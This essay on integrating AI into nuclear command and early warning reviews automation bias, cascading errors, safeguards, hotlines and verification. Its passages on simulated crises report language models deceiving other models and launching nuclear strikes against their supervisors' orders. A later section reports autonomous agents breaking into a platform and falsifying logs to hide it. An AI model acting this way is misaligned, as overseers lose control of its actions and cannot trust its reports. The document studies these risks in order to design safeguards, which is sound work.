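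Shanahan expects automation bias, or too much trust in machines, when people are short of time, under extreme stress and faced with ambiguous information, as they are during a missile warning. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can run an experiment on a president who believes that missiles are coming. Past false alarms give mixed evidence. Stanislav Petrov rejected his computer's warning in 1983, while Zbigniew Brzezinski apparently believed a false report until the third phone call.

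AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, by contrast, that politicians have too much confidence in their own judgement to follow an AI's advice blindly, and that Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep the launch decision with humans because neither would ever have considered delegating it. Such confidence is a good reason to doubt that a president would hand over the decision or approve a strike that seemed wrong. It is less reassuring about a false warning, because a president has no personal knowledge of what a satellite has detected.

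Shanahan warns that a flawed model, or one that an enemy has manipulated, could pass its mistakes to connected systems. Suppose one program mislabels a rocket launch as an attack. A second program, which combines data from several sources, treats the label as fact. A third summarises the intelligence and cites the second. An officer then sees three reports that agree, although all three stem from one mistake. The American practice of comparing satellite data with radar data protects against this only if somebody can still see the two separately. A program that merges them into a single assessment would remove the comparison that exposed the false alarm of 1979.

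AI can process information faster, but Kimball fears that the faster pace will leave people less time to supervise decisions and the plans behind them. He also describes "adaptive targeting", in which algorithms would draw up a list of possible responses during an attack. The president would still choose, but only from that list. If the software ranked options by military damage, it would give low scores to waiting and to a small strike on a remote base. Limits on yield and targets could then lose much of their effect without anyone deciding to abandon them.

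**AI outside the nuclear system.** The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and Shanahan says a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. A leader might not know that AI had shaped a report. War on the Rocks mentions a case from spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, in which false intelligence produced by AI almost led to a war with China.

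*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives another example from the Iran war, in which the American military used AI to identify potential targets much more quickly. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents this as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Human analysts working from the same bad intelligence could have made the same mistake, but a slower process might have given somebody more time to notice it.

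Shanahan wrote that he saw no sign that any state meant to put AI directly into nuclear command. Six months later, Admiral Correll of Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, where they helped to interpret vast amounts of data. Both statements can be true, since much of that work takes place outside formal nuclear decision-making, which is the part Shanahan worries about.

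The Pentagon is also deliberately connecting nuclear and conventional command systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to interpret the data. One of the plan's main tasks is to bring nuclear command into the same network. Kimball warns that a cyberattack on conventional command systems could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and that somebody could misconfigure software written mainly for conventional operations.

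Shanahan wrote in 2025 that even the most advanced language models were too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. Models have improved so much since then that brittleness is now a weaker objection. In 2026 he argued that this progress had increased the dangers. That is plausible if people use better models more widely and check them less often, although a model that made far fewer mistakes could still reduce the total number of mistakes.

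### Language models in simulated crises

Fujimoto and Benz summarise two studies of how language models behave when they play national leaders. In the first, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the role of military or foreign-policy decision-makers. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but escalation was sometimes sudden and hard to predict, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

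In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Some models deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning did not behave more safely. War on the Rocks also mentions research in which some models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options.

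All the models in these two studies are out of date, so the results are a poor guide to how often current systems would escalate. The studies also share the weaknesses of war games with human players, and a model playing a president does a different job from one that classifies radar tracks. The studies are most relevant to AI that suggests military options because, according to War on the Rocks, such tools could bias advice towards escalation.

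Rare failures are the hardest to rule out by testing. If a model recommended an unjustified nuclear strike in one simulated crisis out of 500, a test of 50 crises would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. The officers who relied on the model might then think it was safe.

### The case for AI in warning and planning

McGuire wants to ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, but he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI must be present throughout the rest of the system because it will greatly improve detection and early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also says that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time.

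Agahi writes that software can judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, and monitor the sensors for odd patterns that suggest a fault. The contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the first of these tasks for the US Space Force in 2024. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans to develop technology that would combine such sources and find connections that human analysts might miss.

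Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, adds that AI could correct human error and bias, which may be greatest in a crisis. This point is fair, since people added to the danger in several historical false alarms. Rautenbach also warns that the limitations of AI could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

AI could probably save only a modest amount of time. In Bruce Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the first satellite data, and the president's briefing takes about one. If software halved both, it would save two minutes, which could be added to the roughly seven that Blair allows the president for deliberation. Software would not remove the wait for a second sensor, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view. Planners could also use the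 two minutes to schedule the launch earlier, so whether AI gives the president more time to deliberate depends on the launch procedure as well as the technology.

Better planning could reduce the number of nuclear weapons a president used. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly old, planners may assign two or three nuclear weapons to it. AI and a conventional drone already circling nearby might destroy the launcher without using any. During a nuclear war, AI could also track which targets earlier strikes had already destroyed, so that nobody attacked them again. Either use could save many civilian lives.

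But the ability to find mobile launchers is also among the things critics of military AI fear most. Shanahan, Kimball and the Federation of American Scientists all warn that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an enemy could continuously track its missiles and submarines. It might then build more weapons or, according to Shanahan and Kimball, be tempted to use them first in a crisis. The same system could therefore reduce deaths from an American strike but make Russia or China more likely to launch on warning.

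The two sides agree on more than one would expect from their slogans. McGuire and Kimball both want people to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Kimball would allow AI in early warning under strict conditions. Shanahan expects AI to be very useful in warhead design and safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, provided that avoiding catastrophe comes first. The two sides disagree mainly over how much AI should do between the sensor and the president, especially whether it should help choose targets.

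### Turning the principle into checks

Kimball first proposes physically separating AI that helps with early warning from the systems that can launch nuclear weapons, with automatic "firebreaks" to block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. He would also forbid AI to select targets, either in war plans or during a nuclear war. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* would rule out automated retaliation.

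The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports proposals by two scholars in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

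Physical separation would stop software from launching a missile directly, but a false warning could still persuade someone who can launch one to do so. Preventing that requires other safeguards, and most advocates say little about how to check them. The tests below are therefore only suggestions.

| Safeguard | Who supports it, or why it follows | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited functions | Kimball, NTI, Jiang and Sisson | Engineers trace every connection to the launch system and find none from the AI |
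| Independent warning channels | Extends the American practice of comparing two kinds of sensor | Testers feed false data to the AI, and officers can still see the truth elsewhere |
| Display of uncertainty | Agahi warns that AI assessments may leave uncertainty out | Of the events that the software calls 90 per cent certain to be launches, about nine in ten are |
| Right to disagree with the machine | Follows from automation bias; Shanahan wants rapid human intervention | Officers reject planted errors in exercises, and their careers do not suffer |
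| Testing | Shanahan wants teams that try to make the system fail | Testers who do not work for the developer can delay its use |
| Fallback without AI | War on the Rocks warns against adding AI without redundancies | Crews complete a full warning drill on time with the AI switched off |
| Training | Shanahan calls exercises and war games crucial but insufficient | The president and likely successors take part in person |
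| Incident hotline | Jiang; Washington and Beijing have agreed to a channel | Unannounced calls quickly reach someone with authority to answer |

Independent channels, a display of uncertainty, a right to disagree and a fallback all address failures that Kimball and Shanahan describe, though neither proposes them in those terms. Shanahan does want American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would help a president ask the right questions, though seven minutes may be too little time to do so.

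A manual can give officers the right to reject a warning, but it is hard to confirm that they would use it. Suppose testers plant 20 false warnings in exercises and officers reject every one. Even if the tests were independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that officers accept fewer than about 14 per cent of such warnings. Showing that they accept fewer than 1 per cent would take about 300 rejections in a row. The officers would also usually know that they were in an exercise. Watching how commanders treat people who raise doubts would help, since Soviet investigators tried to blame Stanislav Petrov after he correctly judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.

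For a similar reason, officers need regular practice with a fallback method that doesn't use AI. After using AI every day for ten years, they might still have formal authority to switch it off but no longer be quick enough at the older method. They would then have little choice but to trust the AI in an attack lasting half an hour.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a framework for assessing the risks of each use of AI in nuclear command. Shanahan thinks such assessments must also cover conventional systems and continue as the technology changes. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations.

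### What a hotline could do

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline because automated systems could escalate a cyber conflict before people understood it. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the operation had been accidental or unauthorised, or that they were still investigating.

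This kind of accident has already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. If agents did the same to a military network, investigators might at first struggle to tell whether the intrusion was accidental or deliberate.

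The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. Sisson said that both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command.

Such channels have sometimes worked. Washington used its hotline with Moscow to prevent miscalculations during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. But in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon over the United States. The China specialist Carla Freeman, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

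A reply that takes days could still calm a dispute over a cyber incident, but it would be useless during a missile warning. Even if the call came promptly, the other side would wonder whether to believe it, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. The hotline would work best if officials had already used it for small, embarrassing incidents and told the truth about them.

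### Definitions and verification

Governments cannot easily check each other's promises when they do not agree on what "human control" means. In a 2024 comment to the UN, Russia said it considered human control an important constraint on AI weapons but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a definition. Otherwise, he argues, both could use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy.

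A useful definition would have to describe what the person can do. It might require that the person can see the sensor data as well as the machine's conclusion, has enough time to question it, and must act before anything launches. The last condition would rule out arrangements in which a human is merely "on the loop". The time condition would be awkward for any state that launches on warning, including the United States, which may be one reason governments have preferred shorter statements.

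The Federation of American Scientists notes that even with a good definition, states may have no way to verify that others keep their nuclear weapons under human control. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with older arms control problems. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. They did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. A government could also change the software after the inspectors left.

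Some of Kimball's rules would be easier to inspect than others. Inspectors could look for a cable between a warning computer and a launch system, but keeping AI out of target selection depends mostly on how staff work. However, nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let a rival's engineers trace the wiring of their command bunkers. Kimball instead proposes that states report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do about the risks. These reports would depend on the states' honesty, though inconsistencies might become hard to hide over several years.

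Most of the checks would be worth making even without an agreement. A state that tests its software, trains its officers to contradict it and keeps a second warning channel reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch, whether or not other states believe it has done so. Verification matters more for the promise not to automate retaliation, because a rival that suspects the promise is false may prepare its own forces to launch more quickly.
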